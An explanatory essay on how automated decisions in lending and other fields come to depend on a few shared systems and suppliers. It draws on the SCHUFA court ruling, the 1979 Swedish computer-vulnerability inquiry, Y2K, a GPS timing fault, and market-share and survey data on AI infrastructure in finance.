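# Dependence on a few centralised systems for automated decisions: how it arises, how it fails and how dangerous it is

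## What it means for decisions to rest on a few systems

Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use software to make many of their decisions, and they buy much of that software, or the computing it runs on, from a few suppliers. The worry is that one fault, one shared mistake or one supplier's withdrawal could harm many people at once, and that organisations which have given up their older ways of working could not quickly return to them. This worry predates modern AI and applies to ordinary software too.

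### The layers beneath a loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that a person will behave as others in her group did. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data behind her score and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

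The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU held that when a bank relies on the score that heavily, calculating the score already counts as the decision. It also noted that SCHUFA's position would leave OQ without an explanation of the logic behind her score, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and a bank generally does not have that information.

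An *automated decision* is a choice about a person, transaction or machine that software makes, or that a human approves with little independent review. A loan officer who turns down every applicant below a given score is making automated decisions. EU data protection law uses a narrower phrase, a decision "based solely on automated processing", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The ruling extended that phrase to cover a score that someone else relies on strongly when deciding.

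The score has to reach the lender through other software. The Court identified OQ's lender only as a third party, but nCino's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of an American company that sells lending software to banks, describes one such arrangement. nCino's consumer lending product includes automated credit decisions. The company built fundamental parts of its platform on Salesforce, a large business-software firm, which also hosts those applications and provides the data centre. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, provides another layer for data. nCino has added AI that drafts and processes documents, AI that predicts risk, and AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It lists Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a technology partner, but this does not show that Claude has any part in approving loans.

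| Layer | What it contributes to the loan | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's software | Collects the application, applies the lender's rules, records the answer | Staff cannot process applications, or a faulty rule applies to all of them |
| Score | Estimates the chance of repayment | Wrong refusals and wrong approvals, with every screen working normally |
| AI model, if there is one | Reads documents, estimates risk or carries out steps | Misread documents or skewed estimates; sometimes no response at all |
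| Cloud platform | Runs the software and stores the data | Applications stop or slow down |
| Data centre | Houses and powers the machines | Everything that runs only there stops |

Failures are easier to notice in some layers than in others. When a data centre goes offline, everybody notices within minutes. But a bank can go on refusing people for years because of a faulty scoring system, since nothing looks wrong to the bank and each applicant sees only her own refusal.

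Two rival banks can share any of these layers. Sharing is easiest to see with the score, because a lender knows whose score it buys. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, reports that nine of the top fifteen mortgage lenders have signed agreements for one version of its score. Sharing is harder to see in the lower layers. Suppose one bank licenses nCino's platform, while a competitor wrote its own lending software and rents servers from AWS. The two have no direct supplier in common, but the same AWS fault could interrupt both. The first bank can learn from nCino's public filing that nCino relies on AWS. To discover the overlap, it would also need to know its competitor's suppliers, which the competitor has no reason to publish.

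Banks that license the same platform may also share the same running program. nCino, a banking software company, runs one instance of its application for multiple organisations and keeps each customer's part separate. It has more than 2,700 customers, including Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Barclays and Santander, though its customer list does not show which products each one uses. In its annual report, the company warns investors that a disruption at the data centres of Salesforce, AWS or others could hurt its business. Companies list even unlikely risks in such warnings, so this one shows that nCino depends on these data centres but not how often disruptions occur.

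### Concentration, dependence and ways of failing

*Concentration* is the degree to which a kind of decision depends on a few systems or suppliers. Mortgage decisions are more concentrated if most lenders buy the same score than if each builds its own.

*Dependence* is how much is lost, and for how long, if a system becomes unavailable and its users must turn to something else. Without its lending software, a bank might lose a few days' business if its staff can still assess applications by hand, or months of business if it has let those staff go. A *fallback* is another way of doing the task that is ready when the main system fails. A contract with a second credit-scoring company is not much of a fallback until the bank has connected its software to that company and tested the connection.

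Concentration is how widely a system is shared, dependence is how hard it is to do without, and a system can have either without the other. Every lender in a country might use one score and manage tolerably without it for a month, while a single bank might be helpless without a home-made system that nobody else uses. The time it takes to replace a system therefore matters as much as the number of its users. nCino says that installing its platform takes less than six months on average in most projects at regional and community banks, and may take more than twelve months at the largest institutions. Those figures are for planned installations, presumably with the old system still running. A bank that had to replace such a platform in an emergency would have to use those times as its starting estimate, unless it had prepared a substitute.

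Engineers call a component a *single point of failure* if its failure stops the whole system because nothing can take its place. An example is the only data centre that holds a bank's loan records. If there were a working replica of it in another city, the data centre would not be a single point of failure, however large or busy it was.

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several components at once because they share a part, a supplier or a flaw. For example, two banks stop lending on the same morning because the cloud service they both use has failed. In a *cascading failure*, one component's breakdown overloads or disables the next. If the first bank's website goes down, for instance, its applicants may all rush to the second bank and crash its servers, even if the banks have no supplier in common. Separate cloud suppliers would help prevent the common-cause failure, while spare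 capacity at the second bank would help prevent the cascade.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes *algorithmic monoculture* as a state in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm", as when ten banks rank applicants with the same scoring model. The opposite is *algorithmic polyculture*, in which different decision-makers use different algorithms, as when each of the ten banks trains a model on its own customers. Both terms come from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a field planted with a single crop.

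Researchers disagree about how far the comparison holds. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against inferring that monoculture is bad from a quick analogy with agriculture, and they conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. Raghavan co-wrote both papers, so this is hardly a disagreement between rival camps.

### Three arrangements that go by one name

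"Everyone relies on the same system" can describe at least three arrangements, and people often cite evidence about one in arguments about another.

One operator may make the decisions for everyone. In lending, this would mean a single national lender, or a single office that approved every loan. An applicant it refused would have nowhere else to go, and a change to its rules would immediately change the results for the whole population. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) raises a similar possibility, that general-purpose AI could let a few companies centralise decision-making more than ever before.

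Many operators may instead use the same product. Each bank then still lends its own money, chooses how much risk to take and decides whom to approve. Two banks that buy the same score can set different cut-offs, so one may reject an applicant whom the other accepts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Picking on the Same Person* that a vendor of software for screening job applications may customise its algorithm for each client, and that a client may combine the vendor's recommendation with other information. The number of customers a product has therefore gives only an upper limit on how uniform their decisions are, and the actual uniformity depends on how closely they follow the product's output.

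OQ's case falls between these two arrangements. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a credit score and that its many customers made the decisions. The Court looked at how banks used the score and held that SCHUFA was making the decision. If every lender bought the same score and always followed it at the same cut-off, an applicant could hardly tell a market of independent banks from a single national lender.

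In the third arrangement, many different products depend on one shared component. The products may come from competing vendors and do different jobs. The component can be a cloud platform, a set of training data or a *foundation model*, meaning a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many users adapt to many tasks. Kleinberg and Raghavan's definition, which requires a single shared algorithm, does not quite cover this case, so Bommasani and colleagues widened it to include systems built in similar ways. According to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), such overlap appears increasingly common because many deployed systems derive from the same few foundation models.

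How products fail together depends on which component they share. A cloud failure stops them all at once but doesn't make their decisions less accurate. Shared training data doesn't cause outages, but it may lead several scoring models to score the same applicants wrongly. Bommasani and colleagues hypothesised that the more components systems share, the more often the same people will get a bad result from every decision-maker. Their tests supported this for shared training data but gave mixed results for shared foundation models, so a shared component is a reason to look for common errors but doesn't guarantee them.

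A market with many vendors can still depend on a few systems. If eight of ten lending platforms, each from a different company, ran in one data centre, a power failure there would stop all eight. A regulator who counted only the companies would find no monopoly. Nobody need have been careless, since each bank may well have picked the most reliable cloud on offer. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, describes concentration as something that turns individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability.

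### Four claims in a chain

The concern as a whole depends on four claims:

1. Software makes decisions of a given kind, or people approve its output with little review.
2. Those decisions pass through few systems.
3. No adequate fallback remains.
4. The resulting harm would be very large or irreversible.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Banks could fully automate lending, each with its own system on its own machines, and lending would not be concentrated. They could all use one score and still have a fallback if they employed people able to read a payslip and a bank statement. Lending could also stop completely for two days, with no other way to get a loan, and leave nobody much worse off than a buyer who collects the keys two days late. An argument that automation and concentration will lead to disaster must also show that there is no fallback and that a failure would do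 serious harm, the two claims on which its conclusion most depends.

A shared model is a single point of failure in the strict sense only if the applications that depend on it cannot switch to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure, and it explains that a fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it. This describes a common-cause failure, but it does not show that the applications lack a fallback. A model that serves a thousand banks is a much more serious weakness if each bank needs six months to switch than if it needs an hour.

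Shared errors complicate the third claim, because a fallback helps only if somebody knows when to use it. A bank knows to switch to paper forms when its cloud fails, but a flawed score gives it no such signal, so its alternatives stay unused, however good they are. The applicant then needs a fallback of her own, such as a lender that judges by other means or a person who can reopen the case. EU law gives people the right to human intervention in some automated decisions. That right might not have helped OQ much at the bank, because the person intervening would probably have known no more than she did about how SCHUFA calculated her score.

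Critics of the concern attack different claims. Hedden and Raghavan accept automation, and even assume for the sake of argument that every firm follows one algorithm completely, but they doubt that the harms people usually predict would follow. Another critic might accept that a long outage would be terrible but deny that one is likely, on the grounds that users can easily switch suppliers. Answering these two objections requires different evidence. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing breaks down. Concentration would then do harm even where good fallbacks exist, though the harm could be far from catastrophic.

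Surveys and company filings can show, at least in part, how far automation has gone and who supplies it. Whether a fallback is adequate is hard to know until somebody switches the main system off. The size of the harm is harder still to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI, and that these risks are hard to assess without reliable methods for predicting how failures spread through connected systems.

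## Earlier warnings about dependence on computers and how they turned out

People worried about depending on machines long before computers existed. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued, at least half in jest, that machines were evolving so quickly that they would one day be people's masters, and he called on readers to destroy them all. If destroying them was impossible, he wrote, people were already the machines' servants. His joke suggests a rough test of dependence on a system, which is whether its users could still switch it off.

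In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells and depend on one worldwide Machine for food, air, music and conversation. They have no fallback if it fails, and nobody understands the whole of it any more. When faults appear, people complain and then get used to them, until the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down too.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a computer may work so fast that its operators discover what it is doing only when it is too late to stop it. He concluded that they should make sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer can become indispensable to an organisation that did not need it at first, because the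 organisation rearranges its work around the computer until removing it would wreck the organisation. He thought post-war America could have managed without computers, and that it came to need them because it adopted them so eagerly.

None of the four tried to find out how dependent any particular country was. The Swedish government did, in 1977.

### The Swedish inquiry

Sweden computerised its tax and social security offices early. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes a satire published in 1966 by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, in which computers take over society. Few people were ready for it. Swedes began to argue about computers during the 1970 census, mainly over privacy, and parliament responded with the world's first data protection act.

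Sweden's government turned to vulnerability later, in May 1977, when the defence minister appointed a committee of seven, Sårbarhetskommittén (SÅRK). Its members interviewed large computer users and some suppliers, and sent an interim report to public bodies and other organisations for comment. Their final report was *ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* ("Automatic data processing and the vulnerability of society", 1979). They found no general public inquiry like theirs in any other country.

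SÅRK listed fifteen sources of vulnerability. Four were external: crime, misuse for political ends, acts of war, and accidents or natural disasters. The other eleven lay in how people used computers:

- registers with sensitive contents
- systems whose interruption would quickly hurt society
- concentration
- links between systems
- the ease of combining large masses of data
- poor training
- poor hardware and software
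- reliance on key staff
- missing documentation
- missing disaster plans
- dependence on other countries

The committee did not think all of these equally serious. It did not consider faulty hardware and software a grave problem in general, but it added that an unnoticed error may do irreparable damage. Programmers were still writing the year-2000 fault into new systems at that time.

The committee distinguished two kinds of concentration. Geographical concentration meant that too many computers were in the same few places. At the end of 1975, the three counties that contain Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö had 62 per cent of Sweden's computers and nearly 75 per cent of its terminals. Functional concentration meant that one centre did the work of a whole sector. Nearly all the savings banks used one company, which did most of its processing in a single data centre. One private service bureau,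 which processed other firms' data, had about 30,000 customers and ran mainly at one site.

An earlier government committee had pointed out that guarding a few large centres can be easier and cheaper than guarding many small ones. SÅRK accepted this but still preferred to spread the computers out. It argued that large centres need so much protection because of their size, whereas a small centre is hardly worth attacking. It thought even expensive protection would probably fail against a well-planned terrorist attack or a disloyal employee, and it feared that the guards, secrecy and staff vetting would eventually become hard to reconcile with democracy.

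Someone who commented on the interim report reasonably objected that an organisation that spreads its computers out may come to rely more on the lines between them. The committee answered that this depends on the work. An office that mostly uses local records gains from having its own computer, but if every office needs up-to-date national records within seconds, a dispersed system can be more fragile than a central one.

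**Foreign suppliers.** American companies held 90 per cent of the world computer market by value at the start of 1974, and Sweden had stopped making general-purpose computers. The Swedish committee SÅRK asked computer users how long they could carry on if all imports stopped. Those who felt able to answer gave estimates from two or three months to two years. The more optimistic users expected to repair more parts and to take others from less important machines. The committee concluded that Sweden could keep up its existing level of computing only for a short time, and that even a limited blockade of spare parts would soon cause problems.

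Some of the dependence was on computer services abroad. When an automatic fire alarm went off at one of about 250 companies in Malmö, the fire brigade's printer produced a description of the site from information held on a computer in Cleveland, Ohio. The description covered the site's water supply, the gas and electricity shut-offs, and any dangerous chemicals.

**Fallbacks.** Only a few of the users whom the committee interviewed had a disaster plan, and most had no manual routine to return to. Many said that a manual routine would be almost impossible, partly because they no longer had enough staff. In an older survey, from 1971–72, only 14 per cent of industrial firms and 12 per cent of trading and service firms said they could replace all their data processing with other methods in wartime. One exception was SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, which ran two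 identical centres in different countries.

The committee called the vulnerability of Swedish society "unacceptably high". It also warned that a list of risks makes everything look worse than it is, and that many of the dangers it described were quite unlikely. The committee had good grounds for saying that fallbacks were missing, because it had asked the people who would have needed them. It had much less evidence of how often a serious failure would occur or how much harm it would do, and it admitted that it could weigh the factors against one another only qualitatively. "Unacceptably high" was therefore a judgement about what could happen, made by a committee instructed to think about national defence.

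According to SÅRK, the country had got into this position because each agency or company decided for itself to computerise, and nobody added up the risks. The early machines were big and general-purpose, which favoured big central systems. By 1979 small, cheap computers had made other arrangements possible, but organisations had already spent heavily on the central systems and connected them to each other. The committee thought that dismantling them would take at least as long as building them had.

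It therefore hoped mainly to control new systems, and drafted a "vulnerability act". Public bodies other than the armed forces would need a permit to use computers, unless the use plainly carried no risk. The Data Inspection Board, which already enforced the privacy law, would consider ten matters together, including the location of the computers, their links with other systems, the organisation's reliance on particular staff and its ability to carry on by hand. The Board could impose conditions but would rarely refuse a permit. Existing systems would have five years to comply. Systems ordered by the government or parliament would not need a permit, but the Board would have to give its opinion first.

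Private companies would face lighter rules. They would need permits only for registers of the population or of people who might interest a foreign intelligence service, while the most important banks, manufacturers and transport firms would have to report their arrangements and receive advice. The committee reasoned that a firm's computer trouble usually hurts that firm first, and that commercial pressure often makes firms careful. This reasoning is more convincing for a paper mill than for a service bureau with 30,000 customers, whose failure would also hurt those customers, and the proposals did include rules for such bureaus.

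### The American reply

In *Security, Privacy, and National Vulnerability*, Ware (1981), of the American research institute RAND, responded to Swedish concerns about communication lines that cross several countries, sensitive national databases, exposed computing centres and foreign manipulation of data. He did not deny these weaknesses, but suggested that all of them had technical or other remedies. He thought the idea that "a computer is different" was often mythology that distracted people from the real issues. For example, he saw a fire in a computing centre as a fire in an important building, which people already know a good deal about protecting.

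Rein Turn, Ware and three colleagues then examined the question for AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, and published their observations in 1982. The trade newspaper *Computerworld* reported that AFIPS had found the United States "not vulnerable". Turn was more careful in his own summary, *Resiliency of the Computerized Society* (1983). He accepted that a disruption could spread through a network and seriously impair a whole area of national life, but concluded that modern societies, "at least the United States", still appeared resilient. He also suggested ways to keep them resilient.

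Ware also worked on the AFIPS study, so the two opinions are hardly independent. Both also concern the United States, not Sweden. American firms built most of the world's computers, so a foreign embargo on parts, one of Sweden's main fears, was a much smaller threat to the United States.

Both sides could have been right, even about a single country, because SÅRK mostly showed that users had no fallback, while Turn asked whether a society could absorb a large disruption without serious and lasting harm.

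### Who gains from a vulnerable system

In *Technological Vulnerability* (1996), Brian Martin, an Australian scholar of science and technology, tried to explain why societies so often reject safer arrangements by looking at who benefits. He defined vulnerability as the chance that a specified change outside a system will disrupt the system's function. A town's water supply, for instance, is less vulnerable to the loss of a dam if no single dam provides much of the water.

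Usually, he argued, nobody benefits from the weakness itself. The companies that made chlorofluorocarbons profited from selling them, but would have been better off if the ozone layer had been immune to them. Oil is an exception, because sellers and governments gain from the dependence itself. A country whose cities let people walk, cycle or take public transport to work would suffer less from an oil shortage, but its people would also buy less oil and pay less fuel tax. A few companies can control the oilfields, whereas nobody can control the supply of sunlight. Public agencies have a similar motive, on a smaller scale. A water board finds it easier to build another dam than to mend leaking taps all over a city, and the dam keeps the city dependent on the board.

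Martin conceded that such cases are contentious, and the fact that a group benefits from dependence is weak evidence that its interests caused it. An oil company may gain from people's dependence on oil even if they came to depend on it only because it was the cheapest fuel. SÅRK's account of Swedish computing doesn't rely on hidden interests, only on many separate buyers each doing what seemed economical. Martin's argument is more plausible as an explanation of why dependence lasts, because a software supplier whose customers cannot easily leave has little reason to help them prepare to switch.

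### The year-2000 problem

For decades programmers saved memory by storing a year as two digits. A program that did this could read "00" as 1900 and calculate that a person born in 1960 was minus sixty years old. This was potentially the largest common-cause failure anyone had foreseen, because unrelated organisations all over the world had the same flaw and it would affect them at about the same time. Unlike the dangers the Swedish committee warned of, it also had a known date.

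The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs cost governments and companies $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce estimated about $100 billion for the United States, including roughly $8.5 billion for the federal government. These figures are rough because many organisations took the opportunity to replace old systems that they would have replaced soon anyway.

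There were failures, but no general breakdown. A ground station that processed images from US spy satellites was out of use for some hours and took a few days to restore fully. In Japan, some monitoring equipment at nuclear plants failed without endangering anyone. In one of the worst cases, software at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and so their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until months after January, by which time more than 150 women had received wrong results.

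The US Senate's special committee on the Year 2000 problem thought the repairs had prevented something much worse, and called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). Sceptics pointed to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had started late or spent comparatively little and fared about as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most organisations would have done better to wait and fix whatever broke. He thought officials had little reason to recommend this, since they were much more likely to be blamed for doing too little than for doing too much.

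The comparison between countries counts against the most alarming forecasts. If every unrepaired system had been bound to cause a disaster, Italy would have had a far worse January 2000 than it did. But the comparison is a poor measure of what the repairs achieved, because countries that spent little, such as Italy, still received the same repaired software from IBM and Microsoft as everyone else. Some of these countries also relied less on old custom-built systems, which were the most expensive to check. Most likely, the repairs prevented a great many real faults and a good part of the spending was unnecessary, but nobody can say with much confidence how large a part.

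### Satellite navigation and timing

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, also broadcasts precise time, which telephone networks, power grids and financial firms use to synchronise their equipment. Many of their customers don't know that they depend on satellites.

In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a thirty-day outage of satellite navigation and timing would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day, and perhaps 50% more if it came during planting season. In 2023 London Economics, a consultancy, estimated for the British government that a seven-day outage would cost the United Kingdom £7.6 billion. Both estimates depend heavily on how well users would cope during such an outage, which nobody has observed.

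GPS had a small failure on 26 January 2016. While the US Air Force was retiring an old satellite, its ground software sent some of the others a wrong number used in the correction that converts GPS time into UTC, the world's standard time. This put the converted time out by about 13 microseconds (millionths of a second). Navigation was unaffected because receivers do not need the correction to find their position, but some equipment that took its time from GPS did use it. Telecommunications companies in several countries had alarms for about twelve hours, and the BBC's digital radio service had interruptions.

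The incident was more like the flawed credit score in the loan example than a power cut. The satellites kept broadcasting, so a receiver that checked only whether a signal was present would not have switched to another clock. Most users noticed nothing, partly because many networks have good clocks of their own that can keep time for a while. But this was a mild test, since the time was only slightly wrong and the error lasted twelve hours. The same fallback might not be enough if the time signal were lost for a month.

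### What a quiet outcome can show

When a predicted disaster does not happen, people tend to conclude that the warning was foolish. How far that conclusion is justified depends on what happened between the warning and the time the disaster was expected.

Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that thorough repairs would prevent a real disaster nine times in ten. If the repairs are made and nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real falls only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because a quiet outcome was likely either way. If nobody had made repairs, and a real danger would then have led to disaster nine times in ten, the same quiet outcome would cut the probability to about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument about the year 2000 centred on Italy, which was not a very good example of a country without repairs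 but was the closest there was.

The Swedish warning is even harder to check because SÅRK gave neither a date nor a probability. Decades without a national collapse do not refute a claim that one was possible, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would have. Turn's reassurance is limited in a similar way, since a country that still appeared resilient in 1983 might have become much less so by 2003, after getting rid of the clerks and paper files that had made it resilient.

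Tests before a disaster can provide better evidence. In the late 1990s engineers could set a test system's clock forward to January 2000 and watch what the programs did. A payroll program that failed this test was faulty, even if the repaired version later ran without trouble, but the test did not show how much harm the fault would have done. Wars and blockades cannot be simulated by changing a clock, but an organisation can switch off its main system for an afternoon and see whether its staff manage. The timing error of 2016 was an unplanned test of this kind, because engineers could find out which of their equipment had used the wrong time and which had kept to another clock.

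## How few the systems are and why

In 1979, Sweden's SÅRK committee could show how concentrated computing was by naming the one company that processed data for nearly all the savings banks. Today, an AI system that helps assess loans has different suppliers for its chips, cloud, model and finished product, so suppliers have to be counted separately at each layer.

### Shares at each layer

The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), written by Greg Jackson and Connor Hogg for competition officials, counts the companies that supply AI hardware. Large AI models need chips called AI accelerators, which can do many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the GPUs used for AI, but other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. TSMC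 relies on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, to print the finest circuits. Cloud companies then put the chips in data centres and rent them out.

| Layer | Leading suppliers | Reported world share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML | No other supplier |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix alone over 50% |
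| Software for designing chips | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Over 60% together |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% together |

Jackson and Hogg took these shares from other studies and press reports, and did not define each market as they would for a competition case. The definition can change the shares a good deal. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief, puts the three cloud companies' share at 74 per cent and Nvidia's at 90 per cent, both for 2023. In national studies of cloud computing, Amazon's share ranges from 40 to 62 per cent and Microsoft's from 10 to 35 per cent.

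Competition authorities often reduce a list of shares to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each supplier's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten suppliers scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Because of the squaring, one large supplier raises the index more than several small ones with the same total share. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

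The index can be estimated for China's market for AI accelerators, for example, because the OECD report gives separate 2025 estimates for its two leaders, 54 per cent for Nvidia and 28 per cent for Huawei. The squares of these shares add up to 2,916 + 784 = 3,700. Other suppliers hold the remaining 18 per cent, which adds almost nothing if they are all tiny and 18² = 324 if there is only one. The index therefore lies between 3,700 and 4,024, about the same as for a market of two and a half equal suppliers. China has since restricted its firms' use of Nvidia's chips, so the shares may have changed.

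One company's large share is enough to set a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares. Nvidia has over 80 per cent of the world market for AI GPUs, which alone puts the index for that market above 6,400. TSMC's share puts the index for its layer at 8,100 or more. The combined share of several companies is less informative, because the index also depends on how that share is divided. Three cloud companies with 60 per cent between them add 1,200 to the index if their shares are equal, but 1,850 if they have 40, 15 and 5 per cent.

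The index measures concentration and says nothing about how easily customers could change supplier.

### Shares in finished products

Good figures are harder to find for the products that score borrowers, screen job applicants or check medical claims. In American consumer credit, three bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) hold the nationwide files behind most scores. They also own VantageScore, the main rival to FICO. A lender that switches from FICO to VantageScore changes the formula but still scores people from the same files, including any mistakes in them.

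Health insurers use "first-pass claims editing" software to check claims automatically against payment rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice sued to stop UnitedHealth, a very large American health insurer, from buying Change Healthcare, partly because Change was UnitedHealth's only major rival in this software. A judge allowed the purchase on the condition that Change's claims-editing product be sold to another buyer.

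Résumé-screening software handles large numbers of job applications, but there are no reliable figures for each vendor's market share. Workday, which sells personnel software, told an American court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its tools during the period covered by a discrimination lawsuit. That figure doesn't show what share of all hiring passes through Workday's software, or how many of the rejections were made by a recruiter who had read the application.

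### Why there are so few

Suppose a credit-scoring product costs £100 million to develop and £1 to run for each applicant. A supplier that scores 100 million people spends £2 on each, including development, while a rival that scores 10 million spends £11. The smaller supplier cannot match the larger one's price without losing money. If it loses customers as a result, its cost per applicant rises.

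Chip-making is an extreme case of this. According to Jackson and Hogg, a single manufacturing tool can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and plants take years to build. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024. Cloud computing also needs heavy investment. According to the OECD brief, the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to make $660 billion in 2026. Foundation models fit the pattern less well. Training one is a fixed cost, but every answer uses more chips and electricity, so serving an extra customer costs more than it does for ordinary software.

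Suppliers also learn from use. An established credit bureau knows how millions of borrowers repaid, whereas a new one may have to wait years to find out which of its predictions were wrong. Nvidia benefits from use in a similar way through CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips for AI. Every tool programmers write for CUDA makes Nvidia's chips more useful to later customers. This is one reason AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has struggled to catch up.

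Customers who want to leave then have to pay for the move. If a change of supplier would save a bank £200,000 a year but cost £1 million, the bank needs five years to get its money back, and it may reasonably stay where it is. Jackson and Hogg list several such costs in AI infrastructure:

- Contracts for chips often run for several years and commit the customer to a volume.
- Cloud companies may charge "egress fees" for taking data out.
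- A program written for one cloud's own interfaces may not work on another.
- New chips can require changes to a data centre's power and cooling.

None of this need be illegal, and a long contract may be just what a buyer wants when chips are scarce.

Purchasing rules can also favour the established supplier. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large part of America's mortgages, accepted only FICO credit scores for decades, so lenders that wanted to sell them loans had to buy FICO scores even if they preferred an alternative. Their regulator announced in July 2025 that it would let lenders use VantageScore instead. Jackson and Hogg warn that public money for AI infrastructure could have a similar effect if it goes mainly to large firms or makes projects dependent on a dominant platform. But governments can also help new suppliers. The American military and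 NASA were among the first big customers for integrated circuits in the 1950s and 1960s, and their orders helped Fairchild Semiconductor grow.

Jackson and Hogg do not regard concentration as a problem in itself. High profits may be a fair reward for risky research, and firms may compete fiercely to become the leading supplier for the next decade. They worry more about what a firm does once it leads, such as buying up small rivals. These are sensible concerns for a competition authority, but they leave out common-cause failure, which can happen even when prices are low and rivals are treated fairly.

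### How much the systems decide

A supplier may have thousands of customers who use its AI only to summarise meetings, so customer numbers don't show what AI decides. Some of the best evidence on that comes from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey firms about every two years.

In the Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 per cent of their uses of AI. In 24 per cent of those, the software made a range of decisions alone but was supposed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous cases. Only 2 per cent of all uses were fully autonomous. The firms rated 62 per cent of uses as low in "materiality", a measure of their effect on the business, and 16 per cent as high.

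The 2 per cent figure probably understates the share of decisions that software makes. The survey counted each use once, whether it sorted a few emails or checked every card payment for fraud, so 2 per cent of uses could account for a much larger share of decisions. The survey also did not measure how closely people examined the software's advice, so a bank whose staff refuse every applicant with a low score, as in OQ's case, might well report that humans make its decisions.

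The Bank and the FCA published their next survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 86 per cent of the 196 respondents used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024. Eighty per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions to people, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent used agents, or planned to use them, to approve outcomes for customers, make trades or start payments.

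The two figures of 2 per cent for full autonomy are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a share of uses and the later one a share of firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions that the respondents and questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey.

The evidence that firms are relying more on outside suppliers is stronger:

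| British financial firms | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses or systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Top three cloud providers' share | Above 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers' share | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The provider shares do not measure spending. In 2024 the Bank asked each firm to name its top three suppliers of cloud services, models and data, and counted the names. A firm that ran everything on Amazon's cloud counted the same as one that used it for a single small tool. The 2026 figures are for "provider relationships", and the model figure covers only companies that sell access to models through an API (a connection between the customer's software and the supplier's). Even so, a rise from 18 to 54 per cent is probably too large for changes in wording to explain.

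The kind of AI in use also changed. In 2024 the most common technique was gradient boosting, a statistical method that a bank can train on its own records and run on its own machines. It accounted for 32 per cent of uses, while foundation models accounted for 17 per cent. Lewis Silkin reports that by 2026 generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56 per cent of systems. Most firms get the models behind these systems from someone else.

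Outside suppliers have also moved into more important work. In 2024 firms rated 16 per cent of bought-in uses as highly material, the same proportion as for all uses. Two years later outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of all systems but 53 per cent of the highly material ones. Only 24 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the systems they bought, compared with 77 per cent for those they built. According to Legal 500, 81 per cent relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for highly material bought-in systems. This reliance probably helps established suppliers, who can more easily pay for the audits and legal work.

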